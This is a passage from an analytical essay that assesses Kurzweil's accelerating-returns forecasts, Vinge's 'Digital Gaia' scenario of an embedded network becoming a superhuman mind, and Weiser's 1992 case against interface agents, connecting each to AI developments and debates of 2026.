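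The dates also depend surprisingly little on the estimate of the brain's power. If the brain is a thousand times more powerful than Kurzweil thought, the first date comes only about nine years later. The curve is a much bigger risk, because he extends it half a century past the last machine on the plot.

### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil makes a broader claim about the overall rate of technical progress, which he says doubles every decade. The twenty-first century would then bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and the first hundred of those years would take only 25. The results depend on how one adds up the decades. If every decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the century's total is

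10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years

This overstates the total because progress at the start of each decade is half as fast as at the end. With continuous growth, the total is 10/ln 2 × (2^10 − 1), or about 14,800.

| Period | Decades at their closing rate | Continuous growth | Kurzweil's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty-first century | 20,460 years | about 14,800 | about 20,000 |
| Its first 25 years | 100 years | about 67 | 100 |
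| Twentieth century | about 20 years | about 14 | 25, or 20 in a later essay |

Kurzweil seems to have used the first method. Under continuous growth, a century of progress takes 30 years instead of 25. With either method, the twenty-first century has 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth, close to his "almost a thousand times".

Engineers can measure calculations per second, but Kurzweil has no comparable measure for a year of progress. He relies on how long major inventions, such as the web and the mobile phone, took to spread. Someone who chose different inventions could get a different doubling time.

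The historian Michael Bess argues in *Appendix L* of one of his books that such growth becomes absurd if taken literally. In his account, Kurzweil's process doubles in fourteen years, then in seven more, and so on. Intervals that keep halving this way add up to 28 years, by which time progress would be infinite. The objection is fair for halving intervals, but a rate that doubles every ten years always takes another ten years to double and never becomes infinite. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) objects more generally that people arrive at the singularity by following the idea of exponential growth to its logical conclusion. His objection fits the figure of 20,000 years better than it fits the plot of 49 machines, which at least records something that happened.

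### A date for the disappearance of computers

Kurzweil used the trend to predict dates for particular inventions, and ubiquitous computing was one of the first. Technology was getting cheaper and also shrinking by a factor of about 5.6 per decade in each dimension. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil expected glasses and contact lenses to write images directly onto the retina by the end of the decade. The electronics would be in the glasses and woven into clothes, "so computers as distinct objects will disappear". Kurzweil (2002), in *Accelerating Intelligence*, gave the date as 2009. At TED in February 2005, he gave 2010 and added that computers would also be in people's surroundings.

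Kurzweil saw the disappearance of the computer as a milestone on the way to the singularity. He expected that around 2029 robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain and produce virtual reality from within, and that they would later extend memory and thought. A device a millimetre across in 2001, shrinking at Kurzweil's rate, would be about the size of a red blood cell by 2029. Computers would move from the desk to clothing and then into the bloodstream, where they would begin to merge with their users.

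Kurzweil and Weiser both wrote that computers would disappear, but Weiser meant that people would stop paying attention to them. Kurzweil's computers would be too small to see and would surround users with a virtual world that took up all their attention.

The science journalist John Rennie assessed the forecast in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). Taken literally, the forecast was false, because computers had not disappeared by 2010. Kurzweil might have meant that phones, tablets and cars would take over work that had once needed a computer. That was true in 2010, but it was already true when he gave the TED talk. The BlackBerry smartphone and the Treo had both come out in 2002, and some of the audience were probably carrying one.

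Rennie found the same looseness in a prediction from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that by 2009 people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. Even counting music players and chip-enabled credit cards, Rennie doubted that many people had a dozen. When the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven forecasts for 2009 that looked wrong, Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108. He scored 89 of them as entirely correct, 13 as "essentially correct" because they would come true within a few years, 3 as partially correct, 2 as about ten years early and 1 as wrong.

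Kurzweil defended his forecast about displays in glasses by saying that some existed and that he had never said they would be common. He had said that three-dimensional chips would be common, however, and he insisted that they were. Rennie cited a 2008 market survey which projected that even by 2015 such chips would make up only about a quarter of the memory market and 6 per cent of the rest. Rennie concluded that most of the forecasts have so many loopholes that they are nearly unfalsifiable.

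Kurzweil told Anissimov that he welcomed accountability, but that reviewers should not select a few failures or read his words myopically. He also objected to Rennie's article, especially the word "foolproof", which an editor had inserted without Rennie's knowledge. His full defence, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, is dated October 2010 but mentions a memory chip that Samsung announced that December. In it he marks 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The share he considered entirely correct had fallen from 82 to 78 per cent, and the share at least essentially correct from 94 to 86 per cent.

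Kurzweil has a point about selection, because seven failures out of 108 would be a very good record. But he graded his own predictions and interpreted their wording generously. A separate list in the same document covers his forecasts for 2010, including one that computers would be "essentially invisible", woven into clothes and embedded in furniture. He marked it correct, citing estimates that manufacturers had shipped 3.8 billion embedded microprocessors in 2009 and that a home contained 30 to 100 of them. He also counted phones in shirt pockets. The figures show that chips were widespread, but carrying a phone in a pocket is different from having a computer woven into the fabric. VDC Research, the market research firm he cited, estimated that only about 25 million of the 500 million processors for wearable devices that year went into clothing.

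### The forecasts in 2026

Kurzweil wrote that a forecast for 2010 would still be essentially correct if it came true by 2013. He expected displays in glasses to become common within a couple of years, but they did not. Meta began selling glasses with a small display in one lens in 2025, and contact lenses that write images onto the retina are not an ordinary consumer product. Watches, earphones, doorbells and cars all contain computers, much as he predicted, but in 2026 the computer people use most is still a handheld phone.

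His software forecasts have been more accurate. One grader in *Assessing Kurzweil: The Results*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, thought that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but did much better on software. Glasses with live captions and translation apps for ordinary conversation had arrived later than he forecast, but the grader doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted them by extrapolating from the speech and translation software of the time. This fits poorly with the law of accelerating returns, which Kurzweil had measured mainly in hardware.

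In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, published in June 2024, Kurzweil still expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, his two most important dates. He has bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine will be able to pass as human by 2029. None of his equations produce the 2045 date. An exponential curve has no special point, as Kelly pointed out, so Kurzweil had to decide how much change would be enough to count as the singularity, and in 2005 he wrote that he "set the date".

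In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2020) agrees with Kurzweil that people underestimate exponential growth, but sees obvious weaknesses in how he equates intelligence with processing power. Kurzweil had partly anticipated this objection in 2001, when he called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and said that the software mattered even more. He thought the most compelling way to get the software was to scan a human brain in detail and copy its methods. He also described training large neural networks to read and then having them read all the world's books and journals. The leading models of 2026 came from something much closer to the second method, and nobody has yet scanned a whole human brain in the detail he wanted.

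Recent results in mathematics partly support Müller's objection. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult problems. Fourteen months earlier, the best score had been about 5 per cent. Under Kurzweil's formula, computing becomes only about two and a half times cheaper in that time, which is too little to explain the jump. Developers also spent far more on computing, which his model includes as N. They improved their algorithms and training methods too, which the model leaves out because W covers only knowledge of how to build computers. METR likewise found that Anthropic's progress had sped up without faster growth in training compute.

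Other results show how much processing power can add once the software is good enough. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is roughly a century of continuous work for a single agent. (The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.) Cheap computing let OpenAI run thousands of copies of a capable model at once. Kurzweil could have estimated from a graph of computing prices roughly when that would be affordable, but not when anyone would have a sufficiently capable model.

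## Could a network of embedded computers become a superhuman mind?

Good and Kurzweil both expected people to build a machine mind deliberately. Vinge also considered that one could emerge without anyone intending it. In this scenario, engineers put chips into everyday objects for ordinary reasons and connect them, and the network as a whole eventually surpasses human intelligence.

### From awakened artifacts to Digital Gaia

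Vinge's 1993 paper mentions this idea in only one sentence, about artifacts that seem to awaken together, in a passage on how the singularity might first appear. He thought its arrival could surprise even researchers who believed they were only adjusting a few parameters. He separately described a route to superhuman intelligence through large networks, but it included the networks' users, so people would do much of the thinking.

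By 2005, Vinge treated the embedded network as a separate path. His *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005) proposed that reality should be its own database. Every object would hold data on what it was and where it was, and could exchange messages with nearby objects and, through them, with the rest of the world. A lost wrench would report its own position, so its owner would not have to look it up in a record. The notes for Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* list an internet that comes alive and successful "fine-grained distributed systems" as separate possibilities.

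Vinge named the second of these Digital Gaia in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), a special report in which he set out five scenarios:

| Scenario | What becomes superhuman |
|---|---|
| AI | A computer system |
| Intelligence amplification | A person closely coupled to a computer |
| Biomedical | A person with an improved brain |
| Internet | Humanity together with its networks, computers and databases |
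| Digital Gaia | The network of embedded microprocessors |

The Internet scenario, unlike Digital Gaia, includes people. Four years later, in the talk *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, Vinge (2012) described projects in which online volunteers looked for patterns in very large data sets. The organisers had expected the analysis to take about a year, but the volunteers finished it in 100 hours. The network connected the volunteers, who recognised the patterns themselves. The blog post *How Group Minds Differ* uses a generous standard by which human groups already count as larger minds, and notes that the human mind evolved mainly to work in bands of 20 to 50 foragers. Vinge accepted that under the Internet scenario people might still be arguing about whether the singularity had happened.

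Vinge thought Digital Gaia would be harder to deny because everyday objects would behave so strangely. His definition, quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, requires the network to be "sufficiently effective to be considered a superhuman being". This depends on what the network can do, so a network could meet the definition without being conscious.

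In notes for a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) called Digital Gaia a "clearcut, credible path to the Singularity", but he did not say whether he expected one mind or many from the embedded network. The name "Gaia" suggests a single being, while two of his comparisons suggest many. Journalists often asked him whether the singularity was just a version of the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven at the end of the world. He replied that if Digital Gaia resembled any religious idea it was animism, in which objects and places have spirits, usually a great many of them. In the same notes he moved away from his old analogy for the singularity, the rise of humans among the animals, towards the Cambrian explosion, which produced a great variety of new life forms.

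By 2012, Digital Gaia was the path to superhuman intelligence that scared Vinge most. He guessed that the world was about 5 per cent of the way to having a microprocessor in every artifact. People rely on a door to stay where it was, and he feared that once doors were part of Digital Gaia, reality would be only as stable as the financial markets. He didn't know how to make the markets stable, and had even less idea how to deal with this. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index had lost about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of them in the next twenty, as automated trading programs reacted to one another. No superhuman being was involved. Simple programs can make a system behave very strangely, so strange behaviour from doors and lamps would be weak evidence that a mind had appeared.

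### What more devices would add

To be one superhuman mind, a network would need to sense and act on the world in many places, pass information around quickly enough to use it, and have something that counts as a shared aim. To start an intelligence explosion, it would also need to improve itself.

More devices give a network more ways to sense and act. A farm can water each plant separately with ten thousand moisture sensors and valves, but not with ten.

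Even so, a million sensors may together have very little intelligence. In the IEEE Spectrum report, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi consider a digital camera with a million photodiodes, each of which registers only light or dark. The camera's sensor can record 2 to the power of a million different patterns, but each photodiode works independently, and together they are no smarter than one. Koch and Tononi were writing about consciousness, which they think depends on how much a system integrates information. Their point about independence also applies to intelligence, because nothing in the sensor compares one photodiode's signal with another's.

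Suppose a million street cameras feed one AI model, which can compare their views and follow a car across a city. The cameras may still not be part of the mind. Tononi argues that input pathways can be attached to an integrated system without being part of it, and gives the retina as an example. Disconnecting a thousand cameras would deprive the model of their views, but without the model nothing would follow the car, even though all the cameras would keep recording.

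Adding devices to a network can slow communication across it. Vinge's devices communicate directly only with neighbours a few metres away. If they are 5 metres apart, a message needs 4,000 hops to cross a city 20 kilometres wide, which takes four seconds at a millisecond a hop. With twice as many devices along the way, it takes eight. Engineers avoid this delay by sending messages over a fibre-optic line, in which light can travel halfway round the Earth in about a tenth of a second, so a planetary mind could react about as fast as a person.

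A planetary network would still be slower than a machine in one building at any task that needs constant exchange between its parts. Two chips 100 metres apart can exchange a signal in half a microsecond, about 200,000 times faster than two chips on opposite sides of the planet. Sandberg (1999) points out in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* that the faster a system's processors are, the longer its internal delays seem from the inside. A very fast system therefore has to be compact, or consist of modules that do most of their work locally.

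### Ants, power grids and markets

Ant colonies show how much simple units can do when they have a common interest. When rock ants need a new nest, scouts inspect the candidates and recruit other ants more quickly to the better ones. Once enough ants have gathered at one site, the colony moves. No single ant compares all the sites. The workers rarely reproduce, so natural selection has favoured workers that serve the colony. Embedded chips have not been through such selection. In one house the lock may serve the householder, the meter the electricity company and the television its advertisers, and a hundred more chips would probably add more interests. The chips do share a vulnerability to electromagnetic pulses. In the April 2005 talk Vinge warned that civilisation was coming to depend on semiconductors everywhere, and that a pulse could disable a great many of them at once.

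A power grid is more tightly linked than most computer networks. Its generators turn in step across a whole region, and when one fails, the others respond within seconds. It even has a goal of sorts, because engineers designed it to keep the frequency close to 50 or 60 cycles a second. But it can't solve any other problem, and adding power stations only lets it do the same thing on a larger scale.

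A stock market combines what millions of people know into prices, and it can value companies better than most of its traders can, even though they are trying to profit at one another's expense. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes markets from group agents such as companies, which act coherently and may have goals that none of their members has. A company can decide to leave one business and enter another, while a market has no way to make such a decision. Superhuman performance at one task therefore doesn't require a shared aim, but Vinge's "superhuman being" seems to require one, since it would have to choose what to work on.

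Good's remark that tightly linked machines are one or several "by definition" leaves out their aims. Two chess programs can exchange moves over the fastest link and still be two players. If they also shared an aim, the remark would be more convincing, and it would matter less whether people called them one machine or several. A person dealing with them would need to know whether an agreement with one bound the other, and whether switching one off stopped the other.

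### Why size alone is not enough

Vinge expected the singularity to be a "hard takeoff", a transformation within hours, partly because malicious software can spread so quickly. His example was the Slammer worm, which in January 2003 infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet in about ten minutes. But every copy was the same 376 bytes, and spreading to tens of thousands of machines did not make the worm more capable. Embedded devices sometimes improve after people buy them, but usually because the manufacturer's programmers have written an update.

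The best reason to take Digital Gaia seriously is that large networks can do things small ones cannot. Good, in a note to his 1962 essay, passed on a warning from a colleague, R. A. Fairthorne, that experiments on artificial neural networks might be very misleading if the number of components was too small. Fairthorne was right, since neural networks that could do little when small became fluent in dozens of languages when developers made them much larger. But the developers also trained them, adjusting every connection to improve one measure of success. Nobody trains the world's thermostats and door locks this way, so we can infer little from the success of large neural networks about what would happen if there were more of these devices.

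Others have also seen the network as hardware that lacks the right software. In *Vinge's Singularity*, Treder (2008) thought that millions of linked computers the size of a grain of sand could easily supply the hardware for superintelligence, but that the software was an open question. Bostrom imagined the internet as a "virtual skull" that lacked only one crucial ingredient for explosive growth and could "blaze up with superintelligence" when it arrived. On this view the awakening could be as sudden as Vinge suggested, but someone would have to supply the missing ingredient. By 2007, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought an unnoticed mind might already exist on Google's servers, had asked Peter Norvig, a senior scientist at the company, whether anyone had seen unexpected emergent properties there, and Norvig said no.

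Better coordination might be enough to turn some networks into a superhuman mind. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) presents a mathematical model of agents that share resources such as a task queue or a codebase. Agents doing the same thing get in one another's way, so they do better in different roles. In the model, an operator can produce system-wide coordination just by improving the routing or reducing noise in the channels. The agents themselves don't change, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the new coordination. But their sophistication limits what they can organise. Crude agents can sustain a coder and a reviewer but not an organisation, and embedded computers such as thermostats are much cruder than those agents.

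### Where the computing is in 2026

Comparisons between embedded chips and AI data centres can only be rough. A typical microcontroller, such as the one in a washing machine, performs around 100 million simple operations a second. An Nvidia H100, which AI developers have used widely since 2023, performs about a thousand trillion. In 2024, xAI opened a data centre in Memphis with about 100,000 H100s. Matching it would take a trillion microcontrollers, or about 120 for every person alive. Larger data centres have opened since.

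The AI processor in a recent phone performs tens of trillions of operations a second, so a few million phones could in theory match the Memphis data centre. In practice they could not work together nearly as well as the data centre's chips, because they exchange data far more slowly. An H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with other chips in its server, while a phone on a good connection might upload 10 megabytes a second, about 90,000 times less.

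Memory is another limit. The language model that Apple put on its phones in 2024 has about 3 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At half a byte each, they take up 1.5 gigabytes, three thousand times the memory of a microcontroller with half a megabyte. Three thousand of these microcontrollers could hold the model between them, but they would have to exchange partial results for every word it produced. Memory also limits phones, so they run small models for jobs such as summarising messages and send harder requests to a data centre.

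Researchers now often expect superhuman AI to come from many cooperating agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists large groups of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which it describes as a system more capable than large organisations of people. The closest current counterpart to Vinge's proposal comes from Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who suggest that human-level general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills. One agent might find a company's filings, a second extract the figures and a third analyse the trend, while a fourth assigned the work and wrote the report. General intelligence could arise this way without anyone planning it, and people might not recognise it straight away.

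The parts are very different from Vinge's, however. Each agent is usually a capable language model, and most such models run in data centres. A patchwork could have hundreds of owners, yet nearly all its computation could still take place in a few dozen buildings. The agents may also be copies of one model, which Tomašev and colleagues expect would reduce conflict among them, so the patchwork could have the shared aim that embedded chips lack. To detect a patchwork mind, they would look for networks that routinely solve a wide range of problems no single agent can. They would also look for stable groups of agents with especially fast links, called "intelligence cores", where they expect some of a distributed system's intelligence to be concentrated.

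Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect intelligence to grow like a city, through billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents, rather than as one colossal mind. They want institutions with checks and balances to govern it. Part of their evidence is that when developers rewarded individual models only for correct answers, the models' reasoning became more like a debate between several points of view, and prompting them to debate more made them more accurate. If they are right, intelligence may well be social, but the society can fit inside one data centre, without processors embedded throughout our surroundings.

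Central minds with remote bodies therefore fit 2026 better than Digital Gaia does. Good described a similar arrangement in 1962, with the robots' brains in the main machines, but today's machines belong to competing companies and run many copies of their models at once. Phones, cameras and cars serve as the senses and limbs, and they process some data themselves when a reply would take too long. A driverless car, for example, has to brake even if it has lost its connection. Central machines are well ahead so far, though cheaper chips could move more of the work outwards. In his 2010 notes Vinge recommended Karl Schroeder's novel *Ventus*, in which the conflict between "big iron" (large central computers) and ubiquity continues into the far future.

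### Smart cities without the singularity

Smart-city researchers work on something much like the network Vinge imagined, but the singularity has had little visible influence on their agenda. *Developing Future Human-Centered Smart Cities* (Ahmad, Maabreh and colleagues, 2020) describes cities whose sensors collect data on traffic, health and the environment, and either send it to a central server or process it on the spot. The survey covers security, robustness, interpretability and the ethics of data and algorithms, but does not list a city's network becoming a superhuman mind among its main challenges. The dangers it discusses include an attacker who stops a train on the platform just before the next one arrives, and software that wrongly rates Black people as more likely to commit crimes.

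The essay *The Panopticon Singularity* uses "singularity" to mean a police state with total surveillance and mechanical law enforcement, and explicitly separates this from Vinge's meaning. Vinge described a similar scenario, which he called "ubiquitous law enforcement", in his April 2005 talk. This scenario requires much better software than existed in 2005, but no superhuman mind, because the people who control the network supply the aims.

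## Weiser's case for computing everywhere without a machine mind

Weiser didn't want his network of everyday computers to become an assistant, let alone a mind. He explained why in October 1992, after a morning of talks that had touched on interface agents. An interface agent is an assistant program that users talk to, and that learns their habits and carries out their requests. In *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?*, Weiser (1992) described ubiquitous computing as completely different from such agents, and even opposed to them.

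### Metaphors and butlers

Weiser based his case on the idea that metaphors steer research. He argued that people do not notice their own world view, and that a metaphor can become so familiar that it turns into one. In one of his examples, biologists who expected a "master molecule" to be in charge took longer to understand processes in which many parts interact and none has control.

Weiser thought computer scientists risked a similar mistake when they took a human being as the model for the ideal computer. He quoted a description of the personalised computer as a well-trained English butler who knows his employer's habits, friends and goals. He preferred to model computers on eyes and hands, which people use without being aware of them. A designer who follows Weiser's model will work on where things are and how easily people can act with them, rather than on the speech, personality and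 knowledge of the user that a computer butler would need.

The example from biology shows only that a metaphor can mislead a science. To show that the butler metaphor was misleading computer science, Weiser needed to compare the two kinds of design.

### The pilot's assistant

Weiser's main comparison was between two ways to help a pilot. An interface agent would be like a co-pilot who watches the aircraft's systems, offers advice and answers questions. Ubiquitous computing would be like a simpler, better aeroplane, whose arrangement of controls, displays, windows and seats makes the pilot more capable without relying on any one part for expertise.

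If another aircraft is on a collision course, the agent calls out "collision, collision, go right and down". In Weiser's cockpit, background displays continuously show the surrounding airspace, so the pilot already knows where the other aircraft is. Weiser claimed that this pilot would no more fly into it than try to walk through a wall. The pilot could also judge what to do, whereas someone who only hears a command must trust it or ignore it.

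Unlike walls, however, aircraft move. Two pilots who can see each other may still steer into each other's path, as people sometimes do in a corridor, and they have less time to correct the mistake. Two airliners 10 kilometres apart, flying head-on at 250 metres a second each, will meet in 20 seconds. When Weiser spoke, US airlines were already installing a system that combines his two designs. A display shows nearby traffic, and if a collision becomes likely, the units on the two aircraft coordinate which will climb and which will descend, then give each crew a spoken instruction.

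In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. One crew had followed their collision-avoidance system's order to descend. The other had followed an air traffic controller's order to descend instead of their own system's order to climb. When two parties have to coordinate within seconds, a picture of the airspace can't replace a command. The command works only if everyone knows whose orders come first, which requires some of the hierarchy Weiser hoped to avoid.

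### The four myths

Weiser found four myths in the agent metaphor, and offered an alternative to each:

1. **Voice recognition is important.** Weiser thought voice might help a little, sometimes.
2. **People know what they want, and a smart assistant could help them get it.** In his view, people are opportunists who muddle through and never do exactly the same thing twice.
3. **People interface with the world.** He replied that people dwell in the world and form a working whole with it, so the term "user interface" puts a boundary where there is really a union. He asked whether marriage was a "spousal interface problem" that better graphics would improve.
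4. **Hierarchical organisation is helpful.** Good leaders succeed by understanding, coaching and enabling others, he argued, and presidents have little control over their own bureaucracies.

Weiser also distrusted the appeal of agents. He thought people were obsessively fascinated by them as human-like machines to which we give life, and he called the ideal behind them "the perfect, all-powerful, slave". He warned designers to be careful about appealing to such an ancient prejudice. Five months later, Vinge presented much the same prospect of godlike slaves as a hope, but Weiser objected to people wanting it at all. He concluded that ubiquitous computing avoids metaphors of hierarchy, power and control.

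### What Weiser conceded

Weiser admitted that ubiquitous computing was harder to build, because it required completely new thinking about whole systems, and that it was less suited to doctoral theses and single products. He thought agents were a better model for some jobs, such as filtering information and controlling who could reach a person. He also acknowledged that people wanted a personal butler, not just a better life, and that a good butler is also invisible.

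The last of these is the most serious, because Weiser had made invisibility the main difference between the two approaches. At the end of the talk he separated two questions: whether people should notice the system, and whether its competence should be in one place or spread through the surroundings. The answers can combine in four ways:

| | People deal with it openly | People hardly notice it |
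|---|---|---|
| **Expertise in one place** | A chatbot | A good butler, a spam filter |
| **Help spread through the surroundings** | A workshop with labelled tools | Weiser's cockpit |

Users rarely think about a spam filter, so Weiser's complaint that agents keep the computer in the foreground doesn't apply to it. His complaint about control still applies, because one program determines which messages they see. His case against the invisible butler therefore depends on the fourth myth, which he supported with less evidence than his claims about attention.

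Weiser was also inconsistent about whether computers should act before being asked. One of his design principles was "when I want your help I'll ask for it", yet he also called for a computer that would anticipate people's needs without commands. In his 1991 story, the alarm clock offers Sal coffee before she asks for anything.

### Who controls what nobody notices

*Moving on from Weiser's Vision of Calm Computing* (Rogers, 2006) compared Sal's life with that of the Victorian landed aristocracy, whose servants were supposed to be invisible to them. Aristocrats could go through the day without thinking about hierarchy because a large staff thought about it constantly. The comparison is awkward for Weiser because it suggests that Sal lives like someone with a butler, even if she doesn't notice one.

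Other people may notice the system more than Sal does. Rogers describes a residential care home where researchers put badges on residents and carers, switches on doors and weight sensors under beds. The researchers wanted the bed sensors to track weight gain and loss, but these could also show who was sleeping badly, or that a second person had got into a bed. Residents' families might learn things that nobody involved wanted them to know. A resident with no say over the sensors also finds it harder to object to them because they are unobtrusive.

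Weiser foresaw abuse of this kind, and his answer in 1991 was cryptography. It can stop an outsider from reading messages between two computers in a room, but it doesn't stop an employer who runs the system and holds the keys from reading them. In a 1992 talk he added a second safeguard, which was that ubiquitous computers would have only partial information, scattered by place, time and situation, whereas an agent would keep everything about its user in one place. This protects people only until somebody links the pieces, as Singapore's road-pricing system does by design. Since 1998, roadside equipment has charged passing cars through a unit in each vehicle and sent the data to a central facility. Large signs show the current price, so drivers can choose another route or time. If the signs disappeared into the background, drivers would still be charged but wouldn't know the price in time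 to avoid it.

Invisible infrastructure mostly hides who holds power. Weiser claimed only that ubiquitous computing avoids certain metaphors, and he was right. But designers who avoid talking about control are also less likely to ask who has it.

### A future that was always about to arrive

Rogers also argued that fifteen years of research had come nowhere near Weiser's calm world. IBM's BlueEyes project set out to build computers that could see and feel as people do. Its listed achievements included a television that switched on when somebody made eye contact with it. Rogers pointed out that the set might also come on when a person reading a book glanced up. People's habits, moods and intentions vary too much for a system to predict them reliably from sensors. This is Weiser's second myth again, applied to his own anticipatory computer. It weakens his claim that ubiquitous computing could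 do without artificial intelligence, because a house would need it to work out when to help people, even if a door that opens for a badge would not.

Rogers's alternative was "proactive people". In one project she praised, children explored a wood with devices that let them hear biological processes and collect readings, and then worked out what they had found. The technology was meant to make them think about what they were doing. Weiser had hoped people could stop thinking about their tools, and Rogers wanted to balance that aim with designs that were exciting or even uncomfortable.

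Many other researchers still placed ubiquitous computing in the near future, and 47 per cent of the 108 papers at the field's main conference between 2001 and 2004 did so. But by the end of 2004, 92 per cent of Singapore's population had a mobile phone, and 72 per cent of South Korean households were online. Computing had already spread through daily life, with patchy coverage, incompatible standards and a good deal of government regulation. By placing ubiquitous computing in the future, researchers could treat these difficulties as details for somebody else to fix.

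Weiser used "myth" to mean a false belief about people. In *Divining a Digital Future*, Dourish and Bell apply the word to ubiquitous computing itself, meaning the ideas that drive a field, whether or not they are true. In *What next, Ubicomp?*, written for the 21st anniversary of Weiser's article, Abowd argued that ubiquitous computing no longer made sense as a separate research topic because it had become part of most computing.

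### The myths and the assistants of 2026

Weiser asked whether interface agents would have to wait until somebody had solved artificial intelligence. This was a strong objection in 1992, but language models have largely removed it. People can ask a chatbot for help in ordinary sentences, and no longer have to "lisp" at a computer, as Weiser put it. He may still have been right about voice. Speaking is useful to a driver or a blind person, but most of the benefit comes from the model's ability to interpret language, and people who type get that too.

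Chatbots also suit people who muddle through better than Weiser expected, since a user can ask for a draft, dislike it and ask for something else. But the system can respond to dissatisfaction only if the user shows it. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human–AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs. In 79 per cent of the failures they found, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The chatbot replies date from about 2024, so current models may do better. Such failures are still a problem for Weiser's ideal as well as for agents, because a person can keep relying on a confident wrong answer without noticing the error, whereas a broken light switch is obvious at once.

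Some assistants are moving into the background. Some doctors now use ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, so that the doctor can look at the patient instead of a screen. These scribes achieve what Weiser wanted by the means he rejected, since all the expertise is in one program. They also require a device that records everything in the room, which he described in 1991 as the work of "a single rogue tab".

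ChatGPT went through a similar change. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which spend longer on a question, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. With GPT-5, the company added software that picks the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose sharply. Most users probably got better answers without having to learn the models' names. They also let OpenAI largely decide how much computing to use on each question.

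Teams of AI agents often use hierarchy, with one agent handing out work to the rest. That counts against the fourth myth as a claim about what works, but Weiser's remark about presidents still applies to the person at the top. Giving one instruction to a thousand agents is like giving an order to a bureaucracy, because the person may not know for some time what the agents have done.

### Adoption or explosion

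Weiser expected computing to change the world by spreading through ordinary life. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold the current view of AI closest in spirit to his. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They distinguish between inventing new methods, such as language models, developing products, and adopting those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the economic and social transformation to take decades even if invention is fast.

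Weiser used electric motors to show how a technology disappears, while Narayanan, in slides from 2025, used the electrification of factories to show how long the process takes. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The larger gains came when owners rearranged the building and the work around many small motors. According to the same slides, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but people used it in between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. These figures are now old, but they show how widely people can try a technology before they rely on it.

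Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Weiser about attention. They expect a growing part of people's jobs to consist of controlling AI, which would require workers to watch the machine. Weiser wanted computing to spare people that effort.

By late 2026 the two had given AI self-improvement a larger place in their work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable model and its effects. They accuse many AI company leaders of ignoring the obstacles, and defenders of existing institutions of treating them as permanent. They themselves take both seriously. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They treat this delay as a reason to ask how regulators could make trials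 faster.

Scott Alexander and his colleagues replied to the original essay in AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expect AI to begin improving itself recursively within two to ten years, and to become so capable that arguments about what it cannot do are irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their later guide that many of the limits on AI lie outside the systems, in laws, organisations and the physical world, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. The two sides disagree about whether enough intelligence can get round an external limit. A better model cannot make a five-year trial end in a week, but it might simulate the trial well enough for a regulator to accept the result, or persuade the regulator to change the rules.

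The argument from slow adoption is weakest inside the AI companies, where a self-improvement loop would begin. A hospital adopting a new model has to deal with regulators, insurers and staff who learned another way of working. An AI laboratory can use its own model the day it is ready, and its employees are unusually keen to do so. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites Anthropic's claim in May that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company merged. METR later measured an acceleration at Anthropic, where adoption was hardly a bottleneck. A serious accident could result from a single deployment, even an internal one, whereas the benefits of AI may depend on millions of users.

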